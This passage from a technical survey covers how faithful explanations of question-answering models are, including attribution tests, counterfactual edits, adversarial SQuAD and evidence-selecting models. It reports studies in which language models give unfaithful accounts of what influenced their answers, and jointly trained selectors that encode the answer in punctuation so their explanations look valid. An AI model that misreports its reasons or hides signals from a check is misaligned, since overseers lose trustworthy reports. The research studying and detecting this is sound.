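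Counterfactual training doesn't transfer directly to SQuAD, because a masked passage may no longer contain the answer. Researchers would have to protect the answer span or relabel such passages as unanswerable, and either choice would teach the model something new. Counterfactual training also produces a different model, so it can't help explain one already in use. Another proposal is to train a separate model to evaluate explanations on masked inputs, but Hase and colleagues point out that this model may not reflect the one being explained.

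The objection applies strongly to DiffMask, which in the higher layers replaces more than 95% of the tokens with a vector that wasn't in BERT's training. DiffMask learns this vector so that the output stays the same, which reduces the disturbance, but the masked text is still unlike the text BERT was trained on.

### Controlling how much text remains

Some newer tests try to disturb the input less by masking words at random, with each word's attribution score as its chance of staying. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that this procedure is biased toward methods with higher scores overall. Higher scores keep more of the text, so the model's output changes less and the method looks better at finding sufficient words.

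On film reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average, while Integrated Gradients kept only 18. Random scores also did better on the sufficiency measure, with 0.132 against 0.089 (higher is better). The measures of DeYoung and colleagues avoid this particular flaw because they keep the same share of words for every method.

Huang and Chan correct for differences in the scale of methods' scores by raising all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that they average a target π. Suppose method A gives three words the scores 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09, and method B gives them 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Both rank the words in the same order, but the test would keep 42% of the words on average with A's scores and 60% with B's. With a target of 0.6, α is 0.5 for A and 1 for B. The adjusted scores are identical, so both methods get the same test results.

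After this correction, the attribution methods did better than random scores only when more than about half of the text remained. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the models need that much context to do the task or whether the methods rank the top words wrongly. Either way, the result casts some doubt on explanations that highlight only a few words. The experiments used the generative models Llama and Mistral, and included BoolQ but not SQuAD. They also replaced words with zero vectors, one of the more disruptive choices for BERT in Hase's comparison.

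### Relevance propagation on SQuAD

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Loncour and colleagues used to compare training runs, works without altering the input. It passes a prediction's score back through the network, dividing it at each step in proportion to what each input contributed. If a unit adds inputs of 3 and 1 and has a relevance of 2, the inputs receive 1.5 and 0.5. Earlier software needed special rules for each type of network. In *Always Keep Your Promises*, Lee and Millan Arias (2025) wrote rules for 47 basic operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, that make up most networks. Their system, DynamicLRP, postpones any step that needs a missing number until it recovers that number from elsewhere in the computation.

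Lee and Millan Arias tested the method on the answerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 with RoBERTa-large and Flan-T5-large, an encoder-decoder model. For RoBERTa, the highest-scoring token was inside the model's predicted answer in 97.47% of cases and inside the labelled answer in 93.70%. For Flan-T5, the figures were 98.64% and 95.06%. They present these results as evidence of faithfulness.

But a program that always highlighted the first word of the predicted answer would score 100% on the first measure without looking inside the model. De Cao and colleagues even treated concentration on the answer span as a sign that an explanation was misleading. Lee and Millan Arias ran perturbation tests only on image models, where DynamicLRP matched or beat the specialised LRP software. One could test DynamicLRP on SQuAD by leaving the answer span in place, masking the highest-scoring words outside it, and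 comparing the fall in the start and end probabilities with the fall after masking random words.

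## Predicting behaviour on edited questions and passages

Readers usually assume that the model's answer depends on a highlighted word, and that replacing the word could change the answer. Researchers can test this prediction by editing the text and running the model again. Erasing words is a crude test because it leaves gaps that no real passage contains, whereas swapping one fact for another or adding a sentence produces text that still reads normally.

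Simulatability is how well an explanation helps someone predict a model's behaviour. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two forms. In forward simulation, someone predicts the model's output from the input and the explanation. In counterfactual simulation, they see the original input, output and explanation, then predict the output for an edited input. An explanation is less likely to pass a counterfactual test by accident. For example, a method that always highlights the answer span reveals the original output, but it doesn't help anyone predict what happens when the rest of the passage changes.

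### The "documentary" example

Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021), in *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals*, applied counterfactual simulation to RoBERTa. One of their HotpotQA questions depends on whether two films are both documentaries. The passage describes each film as a documentary, and the model correctly answers "yes". Integrated Gradients and DiffMask give high scores to the two occurrences of "documentary". Most people would infer from these scores that the model checked both descriptions.

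Ye and colleagues then replaced one occurrence, the other, or both with "romance". This changed the correct answer to "no" in all three versions, but the model still answered "yes". Their own method, described below, had attributed the answer mainly to links with the words of the question and not to "documentary". This explanation looked less plausible, but it predicted the model's behaviour better.

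The highlights on "documentary" may be correct by their own standard. Integrated Gradients compares the real word with a baseline such as a mask token, while the edit replaces it with "romance". If the model answers "yes" whenever each film has some genre word, removing "documentary" might lower the probability of "yes" even though replacing it with "romance" would not. The test therefore measures whether an explanation supports the conclusions people draw from it, a more practical question than whether it is faithful in a narrower technical sense.

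### From one example to a score

To turn the idea into a measurement, Ye and colleagues followed four steps:

1. State a hypothesis about the model, such as "it compares the two properties".
2. Edit a base example, run the model on every version, and record whether its behaviour fits the hypothesis.
3. Compute an importance score for the relevant words, using only the explanation of the base example.
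4. Predict from this score, with a threshold, whether the hypothesis holds.

They did this for three kinds of questions.

| | HotpotQA yes/no | HotpotQA bridge | Adversarial SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The model compares the two properties | The model uses the whole question, not just its main part | The model resists misleading sentences |
| Edit | Swap the property words | Add a sentence that fits only the main part | Add a sentence that resembles the question |
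| Importance score | Total for the property words | Main part's share of the question's total | Total for names and numbers in the question |
| Base examples | 50 | 50 | 276 |
| All versions, including originals | 200 | 150 | 1,506 |

A typical yes/no question is "Were Ulrich Walter and Léopold Eyharts both from Germany?" The passage calls one man German and the other French. Assigning each man either nationality gives four versions of the passage, and the answer should be "yes" only when both men are German. RoBERTa changed its answer at least once for 52% of the base examples.

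Bridge questions require finding one fact in order to find another. One such question asks for the fight song of the university whose main campus is in Lawrence, Kansas. The researchers added a sentence naming the fight song of the University of Texas. Both songs then fit "the fight song of the university", so a model that relies only on that phrase cannot tell which one is correct. For bridge questions, a high importance score for the main part of the question therefore predicts failure. The added sentences changed the model's answer for 56% of the examples.

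The third set, adversarial SQuAD, comes from *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017). The AddSent program alters the nouns, adjectives, names and numbers in a question, generates a fake answer of the right type, and turns the result into a statement. Crowdworkers then correct the grammar and reject any sentence that contradicts the true answer. In one example, the question is which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the answer is John Elway. When a sentence mentioning a quarterback called Jeff Dean, the number 37 and "Champ Bowl XXXIV" was added to the passage, a strong model of the time changed its answer to "Jeff Dean". Ye and colleagues used questions with more than three approved sentences and counted RoBERTa as resistant only if none of those sentences changed its answer.

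### Layer-wise attention attribution

Most of the methods they compared score single tokens. SHAP, for instance, works much like LIME but uses a rule from game theory to weight the altered copies of the text. Three methods score pairs of tokens: Archipelago, the attention attribution of Hao and colleagues, and a new version of that attribution method. Archipelago masks nearly everything except the words whose interaction it measures, which can leave a meaningless fragment.

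Ye and colleagues tested a form of attention attribution that scales up the attention weights in all layers together. They object that the weights in higher layers normally depend on lower layers, so setting them all at once may distort the gradients. Their layer-wise version changes the weights in each layer separately and lets the model compute the others as usual. It then adds up each token pair's scores across all heads and layers.

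Suppose the output is the product of two attention weights, a₁ in layer 1 and a₂ in layer 2, and both equal 1. If both are scaled from 0 to 1 together by a factor α, the gradient for each is α, which averages 0.5. Each link therefore scores 0.5, and the two scores add up to the output. If only a₁ is scaled while a₂ stays at 1, the gradient for a₁ is 1 throughout, so its link scores 1. The same applies to a₂, so the total is 2, twice the output. The layer-wise version tests each layer while the rest of the network works normally, but its scores no longer add up to the output across layers.

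### How well the explanations predicted behaviour

The table lists simulation accuracy, then AUC, both in percent. AUC is the probability that the importance score ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, so an AUC of 50 is chance level.

| Basis for the prediction | Yes/no | Bridge | Adversarial SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the more common outcome | 52.0 / – | 56.0 / – | 52.1 / – |
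| Model's confidence | 64.0 / 49.8 | 66.0 / 65.9 | 58.3 / 57.8 |
| LIME | 72.0 / 73.6 | 74.0 / 71.4 | 67.7 / 68.3 |
| SHAP | 72.0 / 70.5 | 76.0 / 75.0 | 65.9 / 68.3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 72.0 / 75.2 | 72.0 / 77.9 | 61.6 / 61.1 |
| DiffMask | 66.0 / 60.2 | 68.0 / 62.3 | 57.6 / 53.6 |
| Archipelago | 56.0 / 53.2 | 62.0 / 57.5 | 58.6 / 56.2 |
| Attention attribution | 66.0 / 63.6 | 72.0 / 79.1 | 69.4 / 72.5 |
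| Layer-wise attention attribution | 84.0 / 87.9 | 78.0 / 81.7 | 70.0 / 72.1 |

The layer-wise method has the highest accuracy in every column, but its lead is large only on yes/no questions, where 84% against 72% is a difference of six questions out of 50 base examples. On bridge questions it beats SHAP by one question, and the researchers found no significant difference from SHAP, Integrated Gradients or ordinary attention attribution. On the 276 adversarial SQuAD examples, it gets about six more right than LIME and two more than ordinary attention attribution.

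The accuracies are also somewhat too high, because the researchers chose each threshold to give the best accuracy on the same examples. The effect can be large. On yes/no questions, the model's confidence has an AUC of 49.8, so it ranks the examples no better than chance, yet with the best threshold it reaches 64% accuracy, 12 points above a constant guess. AUC is the safer measure because it doesn't depend on a threshold. The layer-wise method is well ahead on yes/no questions by that measure too.

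Ye and colleagues conclude that pairwise scores suit reading comprehension better than token scores. The yes/no results only weakly support this. Their prediction rule adds up the scores of every pair that contains a property word, which discards the information about which words are linked. Archipelago and ordinary attention attribution also score pairs, and both did worse on these questions than LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Only one pairwise method had an advantage, which may come from how it computes gradients.

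The scores also depend on the hand-made rules, since a good explanation will score badly if the rule uses the wrong words. On adversarial SQuAD, the rule uses only names and numbers, although the false sentence may differ from the question in an ordinary noun or adjective. For yes/no questions, the model counts as comparing the properties if any of the three edits changes its answer, even if some of its four answers are wrong.

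The rules probably put DiffMask at the greatest disadvantage. It selects the tokens the model needs and so gives many of them high scores, whereas the rules require finer differences. Ye and colleagues accept that another rule might give DiffMask better results. Even so, the experiment usefully corrects the impression from the Broncos example, where DiffMask's highlights looked the most sensible. On adversarial SQuAD, its scores predicted failures slightly less well than the model's own confidence did.

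When the researchers changed the order of the paragraphs, the model often changed its answer, perhaps because answers tend to be in the first paragraph. Scores for words and pairs of words can't express such a preference, so no choice of words would have helped predict the effect of this edit. Separate scores for the position vectors, like those in the Captum tutorial, might reveal the preference.

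### Using attributions to find failures

In *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, published shortly before BERT appeared, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) used attributions to predict failures. They applied Integrated Gradients to the words of the question, with an empty question as the baseline, and looked for unimportant words with high scores and important words with low ones. They then wrote attacks to exploit these mismatches.

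In a model that answers questions about images, words such as "what", "many" and "how" had high scores. Meaningless phrases made of high-scoring words, such as "in not a lot of words", lowered the model's accuracy when added to the front of the questions. Three such phrases together lowered it from 61.1% to 19%, while three equally meaningless phrases made of low-scoring words, such as "tell me", lowered it only to 46.9%. This comparison is good evidence that the scores identified words the model was sensitive to.

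Adding phrases built from high-scoring words lowered the accuracy of a model that answers questions about tables from 33.5% to 3.3%, while control phrases lowered it to 27.1%. The control was weaker here because it used two phrases, compared with four built from high-scoring words. The attributions also showed that the model gave some right answers for the wrong reasons. When asked which nation had won the most gold medals, it chose the first row, which worked because the table was sorted by rank.

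Mudrakarta and colleagues analysed 1,000 AddSent attacks on SQuAD questions that a pre-BERT model had answered correctly. The attacks succeeded in 508 cases. They failed 63% of the time when the added sentence lacked a high-scoring noun or adjective from the question, and 40% of the time otherwise. For example, if the model relies on the word "Australia" in the question, a false sentence about New Zealand is less likely to change its answer.

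Those percentages imply that about 400 of the sentences lacked such a word. Predicting failure for these 400 and success for the other 600 would be right about 61% of the time, compared with 51% for always predicting success. Ye and colleagues got 61.6% with Integrated Gradients on RoBERTa, compared with 52.1% for a constant guess. The tests differ in several ways, but the method helped modestly, and by about the same amount, for both a pre-BERT model and RoBERTa.

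Mudrakarta and colleagues also made some failed attacks succeed by restoring the high-scoring word. A sentence about the mayor of Bracco did not distract the model from a question about the Count of Melfi, but it did when "Melfi" replaced "Bracco". In three of their five examples they also moved the sentence to the beginning of the passage, so the restored word may not be the only reason those attacks succeeded.

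A learned rule can do better than these simple ones. *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?* (2021) used 500 adversarial examples to train a small classifier that predicts, partly from LIME scores, which of RoBERTa's answers are reliable. On the quarter of adversarial questions whose answers the classifier rated most reliable, RoBERTa had an F1 of 92.3, about the same as on ordinary SQuAD. The classifier did worse without the LIME scores, so they helped predict when RoBERTa would fail.

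### Adversarial SQuAD after BERT

Jia and Liang's AddSent attack lowered the average F1 of the 16 models they tested from 75.4 to 36.4. AddSent tries adding up to five false sentences to a passage and keeps the most damaging one, so even people's F1 fell from 92.6 to 79.5. People scored 89.2 when the added sentence was chosen at random (AddOneSent). Most of their errors under AddSent were unrelated to the added sentences.

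BERT did better than the earlier models, but it is hard to tell by how much because its reported F1 under AddSent varies by more than 26 points between studies. It is 39.2 in *Robust Question Answering Through Sub-part Alignment* (2020), 51.0 in *QAInfomax* (2019) and 65.7 in *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation* (2023). Comparisons are therefore mainly useful within one study. In the 2023 study, DeBERTa-large, a later encoder, scored 86.5, and special training raised this to 87.3.

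In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) ran the attacks on more than 100 SQuAD models, including BERT. Models that scored higher on ordinary SQuAD were generally harder to fool, but there were many exceptions. On average, each extra point of F1 on ordinary SQuAD came with about 1.5 extra points under AddSent. Ordinary F1 explained only 73% of the variation in adversarial F1, compared with 97% of the variation in F1 on questions about newspaper articles.

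Plausible distractors also remained a problem for early generative models. In *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024), four misleading paragraphs lowered GPT-4's F1 from 91.1 to 77.0 on a sample of questions that require several facts.

### Coreference and comparison

In *Machine Reading, Fast and Slow*, Ray Choudhury, Rogers and Augenstein (2022) used both edits and attributions to test whether models answer for the right reasons. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large and four sizes of BERT on coreference questions, which require working out who a word like "he" refers to, and comparison questions, such as "Which film came out earlier, Blind Shaft or The Mask Of Fu Manchu?" For the comparison questions, the models received only the few sentences needed for the answer.

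To edit a comparison question, the researchers replaced the comparative with its opposite, such as "earlier" with "later", so that the other film became the correct answer. For coreference, they wrote 100 edited passages. One passage originally said that the composer Górecki had an aunt in Auschwitz. The edited version introduces a nephew by name in a new sentence and calls him "he" in the next, so that the aunt is now the nephew's. They also used comparatives that did not occur in the training data. The table shows F1 scores.

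| Model | Coreference, original / edited | Comparison, original / edited | Comparison, edited with unfamiliar words |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 92.0 / 70.7 | 99.4 / 98.9 | 77.2 |
| BERT-large | 86.2 / 50.8 | 98.9 / 93.1 | 68.7 |
| BERT-base | 82.5 / 39.2 | 98.4 / 91.8 | 58.1 |
| BERT-medium | 74.0 / 35.8 | 97.4 / 96.5 | 64.4 |
| BERT-small | 67.2 / 29.4 | 68.2 / 45.3 | 57.1 |

All but the smallest model did well on familiar comparatives, but none did well on the edited coreference passages. Scores for those four models fell sharply on unfamiliar comparatives. BERT-base scored 58.1, not far above the score of about 50 expected from guessing between a comparison question's two candidates. The researchers conclude that the models learned particular words rather than the general idea of comparison.

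They then checked whether attributions agreed with these results. For comparison questions, they tested whether "earlier" or its equivalent had a significantly higher attribution score than unimportant words in the question. The alignment score is the share of questions that pass this test, and it should count only questions the model answers correctly in both versions. The table gives the alignment scores for Integrated Gradients and occlusion (leave-one-out with mask tokens).

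| Model | Integrated Gradients | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 33.8 | 67.0 |
| BERT-large | 34.1 | 65.9 |
| BERT-base | 83.8 | 69.0 |
| BERT-medium | 82.2 | 42.0 |
| BERT-small | 86.3 | 16.3 |

According to occlusion, larger models rely more on the comparative, but according to Integrated Gradients, they rely on it less. Ray Choudhury and colleagues suggest that Integrated Gradients may be unreliable here, since the large models clearly respond to the edits. However, this comparison favours occlusion, because masking "earlier" and replacing it with "later" both test the model's sensitivity to the same word.

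They also consider that Integrated Gradients may be right and that a strong focus on the comparative may be a weakness. BERT-small gave exactly the right answer to 87% of the questions with "earlier", "first" or "older", the most frequent comparatives in training, but to only 28% of the others. It may have learned a fixed response to a few common words. In that case, a high attribution score for the comparative would show that the model uses the word, but not that it uses it correctly.

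The two methods disagree in a similar way on coreference, but these results are based on few questions. BERT-small's F1 of 29.4 means it gave exactly the right answer for at most 29 of the 100 edited passages, so its 83.3% alignment score for Integrated Gradients must be a share of those, not of all 100.

### What language models report about their sources

Generative models can describe in words what influenced an answer, and researchers now test these descriptions in much the same way, with conflicting results. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), the explanations of every model tested helped another model predict the first model's answers to related inputs. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), the models' ordinary explanations did not help predict unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts. After training to explain themselves, the models gave confident, specific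 explanations that were often wrong. These explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones.

In *Did the Model Use That?* (October 2026), Zhou, Sang and colleagues asked a narrower question. A model receives a question along with outside information, such as a user's suggestion, and must end its response with a line naming any supplied information that its answer depends on. The researchers then remove the information and check whether the answer changes.

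Suppose a user suggests "Lyon" and the model answers "Lyon". The researchers ask the question four more times without the suggestion. They count the suggestion as influential if the model answers "Lyon" at most once, and as not influential if it does so three or four times. If it does so twice, they leave the case unscored. They also count a suggestion as not influential if the model rejects it.

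Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of influential suggestions that a model acknowledges and the share of other suggestions that it correctly leaves out. A model that always or never credits the suggestion scores 0.50. Eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on 1,708 questions. GPT-5.5 scored highest. It acknowledged 55% of influential suggestions but also credited 23% of those that made no difference, which gives (0.55 + 0.77)/2 = 0.66. Claude Opus 5.5 acknowledged only 10% of influential suggestions, and GPT-6.1-sol 17%.

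Zhou and colleagues then fine-tuned four open models on their own responses, changing only the last line to match the result of the removal test. Balanced accuracy for user suggestions rose from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90, and for Qwen3-8B it rose from 0.49 to 0.86. Much of this gain could come from detecting that an answer matches the suggestion, so the researchers also tested only the answers that matched, where Qwen3-8B still improved from 0.49 to 0.77.

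Training Qwen3-8B to acknowledge the suggestion in its reasoning did not carry over to the final line, where its score stayed at 0.50 even though its reasoning reached 0.74. Transfer to other kinds of information was also uneven. Training only on user suggestions lowered the model's score for search results from 0.72 to 0.53, because it had learned to credit either the user or nothing. Training on four kinds of information raised that score to 0.84, but the score for notes in the system prompt, which the training did not include, hardly improved.

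Like leave-one-out, the removal test can miss a passage that the model used but didn't need. If a model can already give the answer that a retrieved passage confirms, removing the passage doesn't change the answer, and the correct last line is "none", even if the model drew on the passage while composing its response. Zhou and colleagues therefore define influence by the answer alone and make no claim about the model's internal computation.

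## Models trained to select their own evidence

Most of the methods covered so far explain a model that was trained only to answer questions. Researchers have also trained models to mark a few sentences as evidence for each answer. Some predict the answer and the evidence together from the same text. Others select the evidence first and pass only those sentences to the part of the model that answers the question.

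One HotpotQA question asks for the former name of the animal that a Congolese nature reserve was set up to protect. Of the ten paragraphs supplied with the question, one says that the reserve protects bonobos, another says that the bonobo was formerly called the pygmy chimpanzee, and the other eight are irrelevant.

### Answer and evidence side by side

In the side-by-side design, a shared network encodes the question and the paragraphs. One output marks the answer, and another gives each sentence a probability of being a supporting fact. Training minimises the sum of their errors but doesn't require the two outputs to be consistent. The model could mark "pygmy chimpanzee" as the answer and select the reserve sentence and an irrelevant one as evidence. Its answer F1 would be 1 and its evidence F1 0.5, although the evidence doesn't contain the answer.

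In *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2020) found such mismatches in two recurrent models. In the one they studied in detail, 11.55% of the answers lay outside the predicted evidence. They also object that F1 penalises a good explanation of a wrong answer, because it compares the predicted evidence with the evidence people marked for the right answer.

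Two proposed scores need no human labels. The answer-location score (LocA) is I/(A + O), where A is the number of answers, I the number inside the predicted evidence and O the number outside it. The fact-removal score (FARM) is c₁/(1 + c₂), where c₁ is the share of answers that change when up to four evidence sentences are removed, and c₂ is the same share when up to four other sentences are removed.

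### What selecting first guarantees

Suppose a selector reads all ten paragraphs, sends the reserve sentence and the bonobo sentence to the answering part of the model, and blocks the rest. If s(x) is the selected part of the text x and p is the answering part, the answer is p(s(x)). Editing a blocked sentence can't affect the answer as long as the selection stays the same, because p receives the same input.

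The selector, however, has read everything. The table shows invented edits to a blocked sentence about a river.

| Edited sentence | Sentences passed on | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Reserve, bonobo | pygmy chimpanzee |
| Gives a different length for the river | Reserve, bonobo | pygmy chimpanzee |
| Now says the okapi was once called the forest giraffe | Reserve, okapi | forest giraffe |

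In the last row, a sentence outside the original explanation changes the answer. The selector may have been matching any animal with a former name, and the two selected sentences would not show this. They also don't show that the answering part used both of them. It could have marked the only former name in its input without using the information about the reserve.

Schuff and colleagues built a model of this kind, Select & Forget, which sets the vectors of unselected sentences to zero before predicting the answer. They also tried a version that keeps the side-by-side design and adds a training penalty for every combination except a correct answer with the correct evidence. The table gives percentages.

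| | Side by side | Select & Forget | Side by side with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer F1 | 63.76 | 59.99 | 63.56 |
| Precision of the evidence | 78.01 | 78.84 | 66.79 |
| Answers outside the evidence | 11.55 | 1.53 | 6.89 |
| Answers changed by removing evidence | 77.06 | 86.05 | 81.69 |
| Answers changed by removing other sentences | 16.39 | 13.91 | 11.41 |
| FARM | 66.20 | 75.54 | 73.32 |
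| LocA | 60.49 | 70.60 | 67.92 |

Select & Forget nearly eliminates answers outside the evidence but lowers answer F1 by almost four points. The penalty lowers accuracy only slightly. However, precision also drops, so part of the penalty's improvement probably comes from marking more sentences as evidence, which makes an answer less likely to fall outside it.

Removing unselected sentences still changed 13.91% of Select & Forget's answers. The selector may have chosen different sentences after the removal, as in the okapi example. Information may also have leaked from unselected sentences, because the model computes its word vectors from the whole context and only then sets some of them to zero. A selected word's vector can therefore carry information from an unselected sentence. The guarantee holds strictly only if the model blocks unselected sentences before mixing information between sentences.

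In the user study, 40 people each saw one system's answers to 25 questions, along with its evidence, and judged whether each answer was correct. They judged correctly 9.17% more often with Select & Forget and 10.79% more often with the penalty than with the side-by-side model. They also accepted 9.25% and 6.43% fewer wrong answers, respectively. Greater suspicion may explain some of this, since participants underestimated Select & Forget's accuracy by 6.40%, but suspicion alone would also have made them reject more right answers.

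Schuff and colleagues conclude that their scores predict users' behaviour better than F1 does. Both FARM and LocA rank the models in the reverse order of how often users accepted wrong answers. But there are only three models, so a meaningless score would produce any given order one time in six. They also compared 19 scores with ten measures of behaviour, so some matches are likely to be chance. The study is better evidence that the new models help users than that the new scores identify helpful models.

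### Learning to select from the answers alone

Marking evidence by hand is expensive, so other researchers trained selectors using only the correct answers. Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, used BERT-base for both the selector and the answering part. The selector gives each sentence j a probability pⱼ of being passed on, and training minimises

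E[−log q(y | selected sentences)] + β Σⱼ KL(pⱼ ‖ π)

The first term is the average error of the answering part, where q is the probability it gives to the correct answer y. The second term penalizes departures from a target share π, and β sets its weight. With π = 0.2, the penalty is 0 for a sentence with pⱼ = 0.2, 0.18 for one with pⱼ = 0.01, and 1.15 for one with pⱼ = 0.9. Selecting a sentence with near certainty is therefore worthwhile only if it improves the answers enough to offset the penalty. The selector applies the same mask in every attention head of the answering part, which prevents the leak described above.

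The table shows results for BoolQ, which has yes/no questions, and MultiRC, where the model judges whether a proposed answer is true. Overlap is the F1 score between the words the model selected and the words people marked as evidence.

| Text available to the answering part | BoolQ, answer F1 / overlap | MultiRC, answer F1 / overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 65.6 / 11.8 | 66.8 / 29.1 |
| Selection learned without evidence labels | 65.2 / 12.8 | 62.1 / 24.9 |
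| Selection learned with labels for 25% of the training examples | 63.4 / 19.2 | 66.4 / 54.0 |
| Human-marked evidence only | 85.9 / – | 76.6 / – |

Selecting evidence lowers accuracy only slightly on BoolQ, but the full-text model is also weak there, scoring 20 points below a model given the human-marked evidence. On MultiRC, selecting evidence without labels lowers the score by 4.7 points, and training with evidence labels for a quarter of the examples recovers almost all of that loss.

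Without evidence labels in training, the model's selections overlap little with the evidence people chose. The full-text model selects nothing, so its overlap score presumably comes from counting the entire text as evidence. On MultiRC, the learned selection scores lower than that. Low agreement with people doesn't make the selection unfaithful, because the answering part read only the selected text, but it suggests that the model reaches many answers in ways people would not recognise.

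In *Why do you think that?*, Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020) used BERT-base without a separate evidence selector. The model reads the question with one sentence at a time and makes a prediction from each. Its confidence in each prediction determines how much that sentence's error counts in training. If two sentences have errors of 0.2 and 1.6, the weighted total is 0.9 with weights of 0.5 each, but 0.34 with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The model therefore learns to be confident about sentences that lead to correct answers. At test time, the most confident sentence supplies both the answer and the explanation.

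This design explains the model's choice of evidence as well as its answer. The model chose a sentence because its confidence was highest when it read that sentence, and no other part of the passage affected that confidence. However, the model can't combine information across sentences. In one MultiRC passage, electrons are discharged in one sentence, and the next reads that "this" is what we see as lightning. A model that reads only the second sentence can't determine what "this" refers to.

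Every MultiRC question is supposed to need at least two sentences, yet the one-sentence model trained without evidence labels was 66.8% accurate, compared with 67.7% for BERT with the full text. Only 34.6% of the sentences it selected were marked as evidence, and this share varied widely between seeds. Training with evidence labels raised the share to 74.3% and accuracy to 69.1%. Another version could combine two sentences, but even with evidence labels, it both answered correctly and selected all the marked evidence in only 7.1% of cases.

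Glockner and colleagues traced much of this to word overlap. A simple statistical model that used only the number of words a sentence shared with the question and the proposed answer had an F1 of 58.1, against 67.3 for BERT with the full text. When they removed the marked evidence from the passages, BERT still recognised 81.8% of the false answers but only 28.4% of the true ones. The model may label an answer false simply because it found no support for it, and no selected sentence can show that.

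### One paragraph is often enough

HotpotQA has a similar problem. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) trained a BERT model that reads each of the ten paragraphs separately. It produces an answer and a "no answer here" score for each one, and the final answer comes from the paragraph with the lowest score. Although the model can't combine paragraphs, its F1 was 67.08, compared with 69.76 for the best model they tested it against.

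The bonobo question shows how this is possible. Only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a model can find the former name without knowing what the reserve protects. When Min and colleagues cut each question to five tokens starting from the question word, the model's F1 was still 52.13.

People can do the same. Graduate students had an F1 of 87.37 on 200 "bridge" questions, where one fact leads to another, and 82.06 when one of the two necessary paragraphs was missing. Min and colleagues then examined 100 such questions by hand:

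| Why one step is or isn't enough | Share |
|---|---|
| Both steps are needed | 27% |
| The irrelevant paragraphs offer no other answer of the right type | 35% |
| Part of the question already identifies the answer | 26% |
| The question only ever had one step | 8% |
| Wrong or ambiguous reference answer | 4% |

Comparison questions were harder to shortcut. When the two things being compared were described in different paragraphs, the one-paragraph model was close to chance.

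Correctly marking both supporting facts therefore doesn't show that a model reasoned in two steps. It may have learned which sentences people tend to mark while finding the answer in one of them. A selector that passes only the bonobo sentence to the answering part loses points for omitting the reserve sentence, even if the answering part didn't need it. The shortcut may also help explain why van Aken's probe found so little information about supporting facts in the HotpotQA model, since a model is less likely to encode facts it doesn't need.

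Min's experiments show that one paragraph is often enough to answer a question, but they don't show that a model given all ten uses only one. Ye and colleagues provide better evidence of what models do with a test that misled RoBERTa on many bridge questions.

Harder irrelevant paragraphs helped only partly. Choosing ones that the one-paragraph model scored highly lowered its F1 to 46.84, but training on such paragraphs raised it to 60.10. *MuSiQue* (2021) instead builds questions by joining single-step ones. Two questions can be joined if the answer to one is a name that appears in the other, as with "Which animal does the reserve protect?" and "What was the bonobo formerly called?". This method makes it possible to choose combinations that require both steps.

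### Passing the answer through the choice of text

When a selector and an answering part are trained together, the selector may learn to signal the answer in code. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) describes a selector that works out the answer itself, then passes on a full stop for one label and a comma for the other. The answering part reads only the punctuation mark and is always right. It still never sees the unselected text, but the punctuation mark is worthless as an explanation of the answer.

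When the answer is a span of the text, the selector can pass it on without using a code. It could find "pygmy chimpanzee" by itself and pass on only those two words, so the answering part would have nothing else to choose. Selecting whole sentences makes this harder, but a single sentence often contains only one name or date of the right type.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, add a case where the selected text looks sensible. A selector classifies a film review as negative because it mentions Iran, but passes the word "disappointed" to the answering part of the model. The answering part does use "disappointed", but the selector has already determined the answer. Training on human-marked evidence could encourage this, because people would not mark "Iran" as a reason.

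To see whether codes are possible in practice, they trained a classifier to predict a model's decisions from only the positions of the selected words. On film reviews, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, the classifier was right 69.11% of the time for one jointly trained model and 54.23% for a model whose two parts were trained separately. As they acknowledge, this doesn't prove that the answering part uses the positions. A selector might mark more words in negative reviews because those reviews contain more criticism.

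Yu and colleagues' remedy is a third network that tries to answer from the unselected text. Training penalises the selector if this network does nearly as well as the answering part, so the selector can't leave the real evidence behind and pass on only a comma. The remedy suits classification better than extractive answering, because once the selector has taken the words "pygmy chimpanzee", the third network can't mark them as the answer, even if the rest of the evidence was left unselected.

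*Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proposes checking the selections with EVAL-X, a separate model trained on randomly masked texts with their correct labels. EVAL-X never trained with the selector, so it has not learned the code and gets almost no information from a lone comma. If the original answering model does well on the selected text and EVAL-X does badly, the selection probably contains a code. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) treats a 10% drop in performance as the warning sign.

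Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to reverse the order. The model first answers from the full text, and the selector then looks for a part of the text that leads to the same answer. The selector therefore can't change the answer or reduce accuracy. But because the model has read the full text, the selected part is enough to produce the answer but may not be what the model relied on. In extractive question answering, this brings back the hindsight bias of erasure, since the answer span alone may lead to the same answer.

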